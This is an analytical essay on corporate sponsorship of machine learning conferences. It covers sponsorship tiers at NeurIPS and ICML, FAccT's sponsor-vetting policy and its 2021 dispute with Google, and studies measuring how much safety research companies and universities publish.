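All five safety sessions present tools that would help a business deploy AI. None covers testing models for dangerous capabilities, whether a model might deceive its developers, or audits of a sponsor's own products. This is roughly what one would expect if companies promote safety research that helps them sell things, but it isn't strong evidence, because the Expo is supposed to be about industrial practice and the rejected applications aren't public. Not all of the Expo is promotion. For example, one speaker argued that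 popular tests are misleading about how well language models reason.

The chipmaker Qualcomm also has a large effect on the counts. It ran at least ten of the 47 sessions, twice as many as there were on safety. Most showed models running on its own chips, though Qualcomm also ran the phone moderation session. Under the 2026 limit, it could have run at most three sessions. Safety's share of the Expo could therefore change this year without any change in sponsors' interests.

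### What the rules leave open

The exhibitor pages of NeurIPS and ICML, and ICLR's page for 2027, contain no rule to keep sponsors out of programme decisions, whereas FAccT has a written one. NeurIPS's exhibitor guidelines stress "the scientific mission of the conference" and ask that exhibitors be technically relevant, but this request doesn't limit what exhibitors may ask for in return. The guidelines mention no committee that vets sponsors.

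The published terms contain no ban that an organiser could cite to refuse a sponsor's request, though the large conferences may well have internal rules or simply a firm custom. As far as these pages show, the programme's only protection is that NeurIPS and ICML don't offer any of it for sale.

Some other machine learning conferences sell more. MLSys, which covers the computer systems that machine learning runs on, has a $25,000 Diamond tier that includes the "Opportunity to sponsor Best Student Paper Award". Compared with the $20,000 Platinum tier, it also adds a better stand, an interview room and four more registrations. MLSys doesn't offer the sponsor a vote on the winner, but the arrangement still attaches a company's name to a scientific judgement, and a committee might hesitate to give the company's prize to a paper attacking its products.

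AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, sells a $5,000 lunch sponsorship, under which an invited speaker announces the sponsor's name to the audience. The European conference ECML PKDD gives Platinum sponsors a keynote at its Industrial Day. This is closer to the NeurIPS Expo, though NeurIPS sponsors get only the right to apply for a slot.

The NeurIPS and ICML lists include no awards or parties, but the exhibitor pages don't forbid a company from funding a prize or holding a recruiting dinner nearby. For NeurIPS 2025, a calendar on the events site Luma included a happy hour with product demonstrations and a meetup hosted by Nvidia and other companies. Organisers can do little to prevent private gatherings in the same city, but they control the official social events. At the Atlanta site this year, NeurIPS has scheduled the welcome reception during the exhibition's opening hours.

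### What companies gain from taking part

Baruffaldi and Poege studied what companies learn at conferences. Their data cover 6,846 computer science conferences held between 1996 and 2010, and 4,800 companies that sponsored them or presented papers there. Companies sponsored 26.7 per cent of the conferences and had authors at 89.7 per cent. About a tenth of the companies accounted for 90 per cent of all company papers and sponsorships.

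Baruffaldi and Poege measured learning by whether a company's patents cited a paper. For each company, they compared papers from the conferences it took part in with papers presented in the same year at other conferences similar in topic and quality. They needed this comparison because companies choose conferences on subjects they already work on and might have cited the papers presented there anyway.

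The two sets of papers could still differ in ways the data don't show, so the study used airline routes. Scientists are more likely to present at a conference if they can fly there directly, and whether a direct flight exists should have little to do with how useful their paper is to a particular company. If companies cite a paper more when a direct flight helped bring it to their conference, exposure there is probably the reason.

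The study found that companies were more likely to cite papers from conferences they took part in, and the estimate based on flights was larger than the one from the simple comparison. The effect was stronger for companies that presented more papers and also sponsored the conference. The study found no effect for companies that sponsored without presenting papers, or for those that presented very little and didn't sponsor. The effects on research collaborations and hiring were also stronger among heavily involved companies or limited to them.

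This is good evidence that conferences influence companies. The study didn't test whether sponsorship changes the topics on a programme, so it doesn't show whether companies influence conferences. Its data also end in 2010, before most of the sponsors' money reached NeurIPS. Influence could run both ways, since a company that gains academic collaborators at a conference may also affect what they work on next. If so, this influence would depend on the company's researchers as well as its sponsorship, and a large sponsor with no papers would have little of it.

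### Recruitment or influence

Judging by the price lists, companies' main motive for sponsoring is more likely to be recruitment than influence. Every tier above book publisher includes access to the CVs of attendees who want companies to contact them, even ICML's Ruby tier, which has no stand. NeurIPS advertises the conference to exhibitors as "an extraordinary recruiting opportunity". A Bronze place costs far less than a year's pay for a machine learning researcher, so a single successful hire could justify the expense.

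Companies also have more reason to recruit at conferences now. In a paper on how firms hire scientists, Boudou reports that the share of new US computer science PhDs going into industry rose from 33 per cent in 2003 to 70 per cent in 2023. Firms typically can't tell in advance how productive a scientist will be outside academia, and a bad hire is expensive. Meeting candidates at a conference, where they may be presenting their work, presumably helps a little.

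If sponsors mainly wanted to promote their views, they would probably value the Expo highly. At NeurIPS, moving from Gold to Platinum costs $15,000, which buys a stand twice the size, an interview room, five more registrations, free job advertisements and the right to apply to the Expo. A company that stops at Gold either can't afford the extra $15,000 or has decided that these benefits together aren't worth it.

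*Like Stars* suggests that hiring gains go mostly to companies that also present papers. If so, a trading firm with a big stand and few papers may be getting less than it hopes. But a study that follows people who publish conference papers would miss many of the students who visit a stand without presenting anything.

Recruitment can also affect research topics unintentionally. A doctoral student who sees 40 companies hiring people to make models faster, and two hiring people to make them safer, may choose a thesis topic accordingly. This agenda effect would occur even if organisers ignored sponsors' wishes and kept them out of programme decisions. It could help alignment research if AI developers hire for it, or hurt it if trading firms attract the same people with higher pay.

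### Jazwinska's proposed safeguards

K. Jazwinska's worry about sponsorship was also indirect. In the second part of Jazwinska's argument, Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* describes a gradual process in which companies decide which conferences to fund, their choices help make some conferences more prestigious than others, and this affects who submits work and attends. It explicitly doesn't claim that sponsors choose papers.

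The post's example from NeurIPS is weak. In 2021 the conference rejected a paper by Birhane and colleagues about the priorities implicit in machine learning research, and Jazwinska considered the area chair's summary dismissive. This may show a preference for technical work, but NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, and Jazwinska offers no evidence linking this rejection to a sponsor.

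Jazwinska proposed that conferences:

- judge potential sponsors against the conference's own values
- publish who gives money, how much, and what they get for it, before the meeting
- adopt firm policies against sponsors influencing content or the choice of speakers
- discuss the effects of corporate funding openly at the conference
- avoid over-representing industry, or any one company, among sponsors and organisers
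- look for money from outside the industry.

Some conferences already had such safeguards, and Jazwinska used them as models. FAccT's policy gave sponsors no say over organisation or content and let them give only to a general fund. EAAMO, a conference on algorithms and equity, reserved the right to decline or return money that didn't fit its mission. An ACM conference on computer science and law had promised to set aside time to discuss funding. These policies predate Jazwinska's recommendations, so they don't show that anyone followed the advice.

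NeurIPS and ICML list their exhibitors by tier and publish what each tier costs and includes, so anyone can work out roughly what a company paid. NeurIPS also says that up to 30 per cent of sponsorship money supports outreach to the next generation of researchers. Publishing sponsors' names before a conference gives speakers a chance to object. Several speakers withdrew from a UCLA conference in 2021 after learning that its organisers had accepted money from the Koch Foundation. In 2016 a European privacy conference stopped taking money from the data company Palantir after participants pulled out of a panel.

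NeurIPS's new limit on Expo applications also helps somewhat to prevent one company from dominating, although the call doesn't give that as the reason. The exhibitor pages of all three large conferences still lack a written policy that keeps sponsors away from content and speakers. NeurIPS and ICML could adopt one without losing sponsorship income, since nothing on their current price lists would break it.

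## FAccT: sponsorship disputes and a stricter policy

FAccT already had a written separation rule before its 2021 dispute with Google. An old version of Wikipedia's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, written before that year's meeting, mentions the rule. The dispute raised the question of whether the conference should accept a particular company's money at all, which the rule didn't cover. FAccT has since tightened its vetting of sponsors, although in 2022 it depended on sponsors more heavily than NeurIPS ever has.

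### Google, Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics research team and helped run FAccT, which Gebru had co-founded. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. It counts as responsible AI rather than alignment research because it warned that such models could harm marginalised groups and questioned whether high test scores meant that the models understood language.

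Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed emails from Gebru and from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division. Gebru wrote that she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it. She said managers later called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract it, and that she could learn their criticisms only by having her manager read them from a confidential document. Dean wrote that Google required two weeks for internal review and had received the paper a day before its deadline. He said reviewers then decided that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

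Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone Dean had consulted. Dean wrote that Google accepted her resignation, but Gebru said that Google had fired her. According to her account in Fortune (2020), managers objected to a message she had sent to an internal list for women and their allies. Within days, prominent researchers began refusing to review Google's AI papers, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). Double-blind review makes such a boycott hard to carry out.

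Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that the company accused her of removing confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network. Mitchell had used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru.

A little over a week later, FAccT suspended Google as a sponsor. Michael Ekstrand, the sponsorship co-chair, said in VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* that the executive committee thought keeping Google for 2021 would not be in the community's interests. He told Times Higher Education that FAccT would revise its policy and would then treat Google like any other potential sponsor. DeepMind, Google's sister company, remained a sponsor throughout, so FAccT still had some funding from their parent company.

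FAccT accepted *Stochastic Parrots* the same week. Google had used its position as the employer of several authors to try to stop the paper, but nothing in these reports suggests that it also used its position as a sponsor. The episode is therefore much better evidence of an employer's power over its researchers than of a sponsor's power over a conference.

On May 10, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), which support under-represented researchers, followed FAccT by announcing that they were ending their sponsorship relationship with Google until it addressed the harm it had done. They also objected to Google's dismissal of April Christina Curley, a recruiter, and asked the company to allow research critical of its products. Queer in AI had received $20,000 from Google in the previous year and Widening NLP $15,000, according to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future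 funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021). None of the three groups had turned down a corporate sponsor before.

These sums are trivial for Google but probably not for the groups. Refusing the money completely is also difficult. NeurIPS, for example, has used sponsorship income to support Black in AI, so a group that rejects Google's sponsorship may still receive some of Google's money through a conference.

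### What sponsors get at FAccT

FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* sets five levels:

| Contribution | Free registrations | Logo on website | Contact details of attendees who agree | Sign at the venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | 8 | large | yes | yes |
| $50,000 | 5 | large | yes | no |
| $30,000 | 3 | medium | yes | no |
| $20,000 | 2 | medium | no | no |
| $10,000 | 1 | small | no | no |

The organisers also thank every sponsor in the opening and closing sessions. No sponsorship level includes a stand, an interview room or anything like the NeurIPS Expo. A company can spend nearly as much at FAccT as on a Diamond sponsorship at NeurIPS, but it reaches a far smaller audience and gets fewer benefits. Recruitment explains sponsorship of the larger conferences fairly well, but it explains sponsorship of FAccT less well. Companies there are more likely to be paying for goodwill or an association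 with responsible AI.

Sponsors have no say over papers, tutorials, invited speakers, committees or awards, and they can't reserve a place in the programme. All contributions go into a single fund, so a company can't pay for a favourite topic or withhold money from a session it dislikes. The general chairs present a projected budget at the conference's Town Hall meeting and post the final one on its Slack workspace after ACM closes the accounts. Outsiders can't easily see these figures.

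FAccT reached these terms in stages. For 2022 it adopted an interim policy, the *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, which put every new sponsor to a vote. In the 2023 version, FAccT began vetting companies before contacting them, promised to show attendees the budget, and stated that accepting money did not imply endorsing the sponsor. It also barred sponsors from organising parties or events alongside the conference. FAccT has since softened that wording and is reviewing its position on such events. It currently says only that it doesn't support those aimed at recruitment or brand promotion.

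### How two objections lead to a vote

If the sponsorship chairs wanted to approach a company that sells face-recognition software to police forces, they would first email the steering committee, which had 72 members in 2023. Members would have at least a week to object. An objection must be specific to the company, cite evidence, and explain why taking its money would impede the conference's mission.

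One objection isn't enough to force a vote. But if, for example, one member cites wrongful arrests based on the software and another cites its use at political protests, the whole steering committee gets a ballot with a link to the documented objections.

The company is rejected if a quorum of 37 of the 72 members votes and a majority of the non-blank votes go against it. With the minimum turnout, 19 votes could be enough. Turnout could easily matter more than how strongly members oppose a sponsor. If only 30 members voted, even a unanimous vote against the company wouldn't settle the matter. The decision would pass to the executive committee, where four of the six members would have to vote against. A tie means the company is accepted.

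The steering committee rejected Google and Meta as sponsors in its vote for the 2022 conference. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) worried that the committee might be turning away only companies with recent bad publicity, even though other sponsors had much in common with them. For instance, DeepMind and Amazon each gave $75,000 in 2022.

Barocas and Hildebrandt nevertheless advised against detailed criteria. Criteria that rule out the intended conduct and nothing else are hard to write, and a company that passed could present the result as a certificate of good behaviour. They knew of no conference that had developed rigorous criteria. They proposed instead that the chairs judge each sponsor against the conference's broad goals, subject to objections and a vote.

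### How much FAccT depends on sponsors

FAccT's executive committee commissioned the review after receiving a letter of concern from community members. Barocas worked at Microsoft Research, whose parent company was a regular sponsor, and the review discloses this as a conflict of interest.

FAccT raised $365,000 from sponsors in 2022, of which 71 per cent came from companies. It also received $187,000 from registration fees and $223,000 from a one-time ACM grant. Sponsorship therefore made up 47 per cent of its income, compared with a peak of about 42 per cent at NeurIPS in 2018.

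Barocas and Hildebrandt calculated that fees fell almost $200,000 short of the essential costs, which they put at $386,500. That figure seems to include $50,000 for invited speakers, whom they elsewhere describe as desirable but inessential. Without that $50,000, the gap was about $150,000. Either way, FAccT was in a weaker position than NeurIPS in 2019, when fees alone paid for the core NeurIPS conference.

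The 2022 conference could have opened without sponsors, because the ACM grant would have filled the gap and ACM covers any shortfall. But it would have had little left for catering, travel grants and diversity programmes, which together cost $400,000. FAccT has the strongest written protection of the four conferences, but at least in 2022 it also had a stronger financial reason than the others to keep its sponsors happy.

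The review recommended paying all essential costs out of fees and limiting any one sponsor to 20 per cent of sponsorship income. It also gave reasons for continuing to take money from companies with a stake in the research:

- Companies may pay more attention to findings from a conference they support.
- Sponsorship works as a rough tax on the businesses that contribute most to the problems under study.
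- If FAccT relied on charitable foundations instead, it would compete for money with civil society groups that have fewer alternatives.
- Foundations aren't fully independent either, since many invest in the same companies.

Companies were linked to FAccT through its committees as well as through money. Barocas and Hildebrandt counted 18 steering committee members with ties to frequent corporate sponsors, seven of them at Microsoft. Two of the six executive committee members had such ties. One was a Google employee, even though the steering committee had rejected Google's money.

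A company's sponsorship may reveal little about its presence at a conference. Microsoft gave $5,000 in 2022, the smallest contribution on the list, but that year it advertised 17 accepted papers, a keynote speaker and nine steering committee members (Microsoft, 2022). If Microsoft influenced that programme, it almost certainly did so through its researchers.

Barocas and Hildebrandt wanted committee members to abstain from votes on their own employers and funders, and on direct competitors of either. The published policy contains no such rule, so as written it would allow a Microsoft employee to vote on whether FAccT should accept sponsorship from Google. It also sets no limit on one sponsor's share of sponsorship.

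### The argument that companies captured FAccT

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that technology companies use FAccT to certify their commitment to ethics. It says the conference helps them by publishing company-funded studies alongside critical research, as if the community endorsed both. People harmed by algorithms rarely appear as keynote speakers, and the programme then tends to treat political conflicts as technical problems that the companies themselves can fix.

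Young and colleagues draw part of their evidence from the 2020 meeting in Barcelona, where Facebook hosted a lavish reception. Google's ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair of activist magazines, and groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition took part. Young and colleagues call the fair FAccT's most successful example of featuring activists, but add that it made Google seem more radical to attendees. Company money can apparently give critics a larger audience while improving the company's image.

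FAccT accepted the paper by Young and colleagues for a conference to which companies had contributed $260,000. This counts against the idea that sponsors can keep hostile work out. But Young and colleagues draw on a theory that academic criticism strengthens the institution it attacks by making it look open. Under that theory, either accepting or rejecting their paper would be consistent with capture, so the broad claim of capture is very hard to test. A more useful, narrower claim is that when a company pays for a study of its own product, the published result is more likely to be favourable.

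### The Pymetrics audit

Their main example is *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, which Wilson and colleagues published at FAccT in 2021. It is an audit of software from Pymetrics, a company that helps employers screen job applicants. Applicants complete tasks similar to those in an IQ test, and a model scores them by their similarity to the employer's successful staff.

The researchers checked, among other things, whether the software met the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, and found that it did. Under this rule, each group's selection rate must be at least 80 per cent of the highest rate for any group. If 50 per cent of men pass, for example, at least 40 per cent of women should pass. The rule concerns only selection rates, so a tool could satisfy it and still be bad at picking good employees.

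Young and colleagues object to how the audit was arranged. Pymetrics funded the researchers at Northeastern University and set the audit's scope. Four of the eight authors worked for the company, and its chief executive was listed last, a position that often goes to the senior author. Wilson was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Because review was double-blind, the reviewers may not have known about most of this.

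They also argue that Pymetrics used FAccT's acceptance in its marketing, where it described the product as "independently audited". However, the company post they cite dates from May 2020. Pymetrics was evidently advertising the audit well before the 2021 conference, so FAccT's acceptance can't have been the original basis for the claim.

The best defence of such collaborations is that they give researchers access. Pymetrics let Wilson and colleagues examine source code and design details that it keeps from outsiders. Without the company's help, they would have had to infer how the system worked from its outputs, if they could obtain them. They disclosed the funding and the limits on scope in the published paper, and stated that Pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

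Young and colleagues prefer to define an external audit as one conducted without privileged access or any formal association with the company. That definition rules out audits by anyone the company has allowed to read its private code. This seems too strict, since some faults are visible only in the code. Wilson and colleagues call their work a "cooperative audit", which is a fairer description than "independent".

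The defence is weaker against selective publication. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. Their doubt is reasonable, and disclosure doesn't resolve it, because readers can't see the funding statement of an unpublished audit. A contract that guaranteed publication of any result would help more. Safety researchers who test a developer's unreleased AI model face much the same problem.

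FAccT has since expanded its disclosure rules, and accepted papers must now name their funders and explain each one's role in the study's design, data, analysis and manuscript. Reviewers still don't see these details. Young and colleagues themselves disclosed that one of them had interned at Microsoft and that they knew the founder of a Pymetrics competitor socially. They want ACM to go further and build a registry of research funding across the field.

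### Sponsors and programmes before and after 2021

The table combines the sponsors FAccT (2018) announced for its first meeting with later lists from Young and colleagues, Wikipedia, Barocas and Hildebrandt, and ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025). A dash means the names are unknown, not that there were no sponsors.

| Year | Companies | Foundations, institutes and other non-corporate sponsors |
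|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google, Facebook, H2O.ai | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, MacArthur |
| 2019 | DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Spotify, Twitter | Knight, Ford, Luminate, MacArthur, Open Society, Schmidt Futures |
| 2020 (partial) | DeepMind, Facebook, Google | Rockefeller, MacArthur, Luminate |
| 2021 | DeepMind, Facebook, Twitter, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | Sloan, Vector Institute, MacArthur, Ford, Luminate |
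| 2022 | DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon, Naver, LG, Twitter, Microsoft | Luminate, Sloan, MacArthur |
| 2023 | – | – |
| 2024 | – | – |
| 2025 | Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, TikTok | Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy Data Science & Security |
| 2026 | – | – |

Five of FAccT's 11 sponsors were companies in 2019, as were seven of its nine in 2025. FAccT therefore didn't move away from corporate sponsors under the stricter policy, at least by number. Meta was a sponsor again by 2025. In effect, Google was too, since it had merged DeepMind in 2023 with Google Brain, the division where Gebru and Mitchell had worked.

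The programme changed too, but the change is hard to connect to sponsorship. FAccT published only 17 papers in 2018. It gave its two best-paper awards to a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and a case study of software for screening reports of child abuse. The first research paper in the proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), is about discrimination in targeted advertising and examines Facebook's tools. Facebook was a sponsor that year, so FAccT was publishing criticism of its sponsors' products from the start.

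Later programmes were broader. In 2022, for example, Ramesh, Kameswaran and colleagues studied financially stressed users of instant-loan apps in India (*How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*). By 2026, about a third of the 325 papers were evaluations of AI systems. The spread of language models is a more obvious explanation for that share than FAccT's decisions about Google.

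Company authorship is even harder to compare. Microsoft alone had as many papers in 2022 as the whole conference had in 2018, but this mostly reflects FAccT's growth. FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2024 gives each author's employer, so one could calculate the share of papers with a corporate tie for that year and for earlier ones. Company employees remained among the organisers. For 2026, FAccT listed people from Meta, eBay and Microsoft as chairs of various parts of the programme, as well as the programme chair from Google.

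Even complete yearly figures would be only suggestive. The separation rule was already in place before 2021, so comparing the years before and after that date can't test its effect. DeepMind also kept funding the conference throughout, while the pandemic and the rapid growth of AI changed it. A better test would compare trends at FAccT and the AI, Ethics, and Society conference, which covers similar subjects and had no sponsorship policy that Barocas and Hildebrandt could find. If company authorship and critical topics changed in the same way at both, FAccT's stricter policy probably made little difference.

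## How much safety research the conferences publish, and who writes it

About 8 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025 were on responsible AI. That share has hardly changed since 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. Safety research in the narrower sense seems to have grown much faster, but counts differ on how much faster. Many authors work for companies, and company papers cover a different mix of topics from university papers.

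### Responsible AI papers

The Index searches papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, FAccT, the general AI conference AAAI, and AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) for keywords related to privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. The table combines the resulting shares with the number of main-track papers collected from each conference in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026).

| Conference, 2025 | Main-track papers | Responsible AI share | Responsible AI papers, roughly |
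|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 5,286 | 8.0% | 420 |
| ICML | 3,330 | 7.7% | 255 |
| ICLR | 3,703 | 7.6% | 280 |
| FAccT | 206 | 67.4% | 140 |

The FAccT figure looks too low. The conference is about responsible AI, yet the keywords miss a third of its papers. They presumably miss some at the other conferences too, so the Index is a better guide to change over time than to the true level.

On this definition, responsible AI papers at the six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Security and safety was the largest of the four topics in 2025, with 641 papers, 23 per cent more than in 2024. But by Silva's totals, the six conferences accepted 36 per cent more papers overall, so security and safety fell from about 4.4 to 4.0 per cent of the total. Responsible AI as a whole fell from about 10.9 to 9.5 per cent, mostly because of a sharp drop at AAAI.

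### Safety papers in the narrower sense

Silva had language models classify 69,290 papers from the Index's six conferences, three conferences on language processing, and EAAMO, based on their titles and abstracts. A paper counted as safety research if it focused on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe.

| Year | Papers at the ten conferences | Safety papers | Share |
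|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Both the number and the share of safety papers rose, and most of the growth came after 2023. The share of ethics papers, which Silva counted separately, rose from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent over the whole period, so safety research doesn't seem to have displaced them.

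Some of the 13-fold growth in share probably comes from how Silva defined safety research. A paper on how attackers can fool a model counts as safety research if the model is a language model, but as "reliability" if it is a narrow image classifier. As researchers moved from image models to language models, much the same kind of work would have started to count as safety research. Security keywords could have matched these papers both before and after the move, which may be one reason the Index shows so little change.

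Whether to count interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as safety research is another judgement call. It makes up 35 per cent of Silva's safety papers, and a paper can qualify even if it studies only a toy model. But leaving out interpretability and the small amount of work on monitoring would make the growth look steeper, from roughly 0.2 to 4.3 per cent.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. That left 6,442 papers, or 6.3 per cent. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They counted general robustness and methods for estimating a model's uncertainty as safety research.

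Silva matched many of these papers to the ones in *Whose Safety?*. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research, Silva's first screening put only 27 per cent under safety, 31 per cent under reliability and 32 per cent under general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 97 per cent of the matched papers at FAccT but only 37 per cent at NeurIPS.

By Silva's figures, safety papers made up 3.7 per cent of everything published at the three ethics conferences, FAccT and its sister conferences, compared with 3.1 per cent at the other seven. Silva also stresses that 97 per cent of safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences and only 63 at the ethics conferences, but this is because the ethics conferences publish far fewer papers overall.

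Very little of the growth was in research on the dangers that AI developers discuss most. Silva found 28 such papers published over six years: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling untrusted models and one on biological risk. The true number is surely higher, because Silva left out workshops and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many of the tests probably appear.

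### Company authors and company money

Until 2012, papers with at least one author from a company were no more common at AI conferences than at other computer science conferences. That year a neural network easily won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, found that the share of papers with a company author then rose at AI conferences but showed no consistent trend at other computer science conferences. This fits the idea that companies came because neural networks had started to work.

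The rise was larger among highly cited papers. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) examined the most highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The share with a corporate tie, meaning a company author or company funding, rose from 43 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 79 per cent in 2018 and 2019. FAccT published this research in 2022, after NeurIPS had rejected it. The figures show how involved companies were in the work that people noticed, and probably overstate their part in the programme as a whole.

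Company authorship has since become less common. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to analyse 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, another general AI conference. They mainly studied whether authors share code and data, but also recorded whether any author worked in industry. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took affiliations directly from the papers, shows a similar rise and fall in joint work between companies and universities.

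The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Companies could easily have published more each year even as their share shrank, if the number of university authors, many of them new to the field, grew faster.

Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, give a rough idea of how often companies now take part in AI research. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) covers 44,832 AI preprints from 2025. Of the 28,370 with clear affiliations, 9 per cent came from companies alone and 26 per cent from companies and universities together. In a hand check of 50 papers with unclear affiliations, 62 per cent were purely academic and 30 per cent were mixed. Overall, roughly a third of AI preprints have a company author.

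Direct company funding is rarer, or at least authors acknowledge it less often. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, took funding information for about 49,800 papers from Scopus, a database that collects it mainly from acknowledgements. The ten conferences they studied include ICML and ICLR but not NeurIPS or FAccT. The share of papers acknowledging company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

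These figures are a lower bound, as Gnewuch and Ruas say, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and companies also help with computing, data and access to models. Google employees who write a paper on Google's time may also see no outside funder to thank, and the paper would then count as unfunded. Authorship is the better measure of how involved companies are, while acknowledgements show which university researchers took their money.

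None of these studies shows what share of the safety papers at the four conferences came from companies. Silva sorted papers by topic but not by employer, and Coakley and colleagues recorded employers but didn't identify which papers were about safety. The best comparisons of what companies and universities study use samples that aren't limited to conference papers.

### What companies study and what they neglect

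Safety makes up a slightly larger part of companies' research than of universities'. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six leading American universities. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to identify 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a four-author paper with two OpenAI employees counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 16 per cent of the companies' papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'.

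The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for problems that appear once people are using a system:

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 |
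| Finance | 9 | 36 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 1.2 |
| **All generative AI papers** | **1,527** | **3,578** | **2.3** |

Compared with their total output, companies wrote little about misinformation and medicine and a lot about hallucinations and coding errors. This makes commercial sense because a chatbot that makes things up is a worse product. More surprisingly, companies wrote roughly their expected share of papers on disclosure and audits, though this finding rests on only seven papers.

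Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed systems, since only 4 per cent of company papers deal with these subjects. But the figure for universities is only slightly higher, at 6 per cent. One cause they identify applies mainly to universities. Outside researchers can rarely see companies' records of how people use their systems and what goes wrong. A university team that wanted to study how often a chatbot flatters its users would need logs that only the company has.

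The comparison is slightly uneven. Strauss and colleagues counted everything in the research sections of Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including blog posts, but for the universities they counted only papers in a database that had terms such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives more detail on the alignment end of the field. It identifies 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, and sorts them by approach. The table compares these with the closest categories in Silva's count of conference papers. The categories match only roughly, and companies wrote some of the conference papers too.

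| Approach | Three companies' papers (80) | Conference safety papers (2,182) |
|---|---|---|
| Training models with human or AI feedback | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness and simulated attacks | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 0.5% |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1% | 0.1% |
| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0% | 0.9% |
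| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% | 0.1% |

Delaney and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to three incentives: a good reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Training with human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, serves the last of these especially well. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes chatbots much better at doing what users ask, so a company would have reason to work on it even if nobody there cared about safety.

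They expected companies to have little reason to take up three neglected approaches: building misaligned models to study, risks from interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design. They thought these might progress slowly without outside funding. Their count ends in July 2024, so it is a poor guide to what companies publish now. But in Silva's count, which runs through 2025, the first two approaches were still very rare at conferences, so university researchers had not made up for any neglect by companies there.

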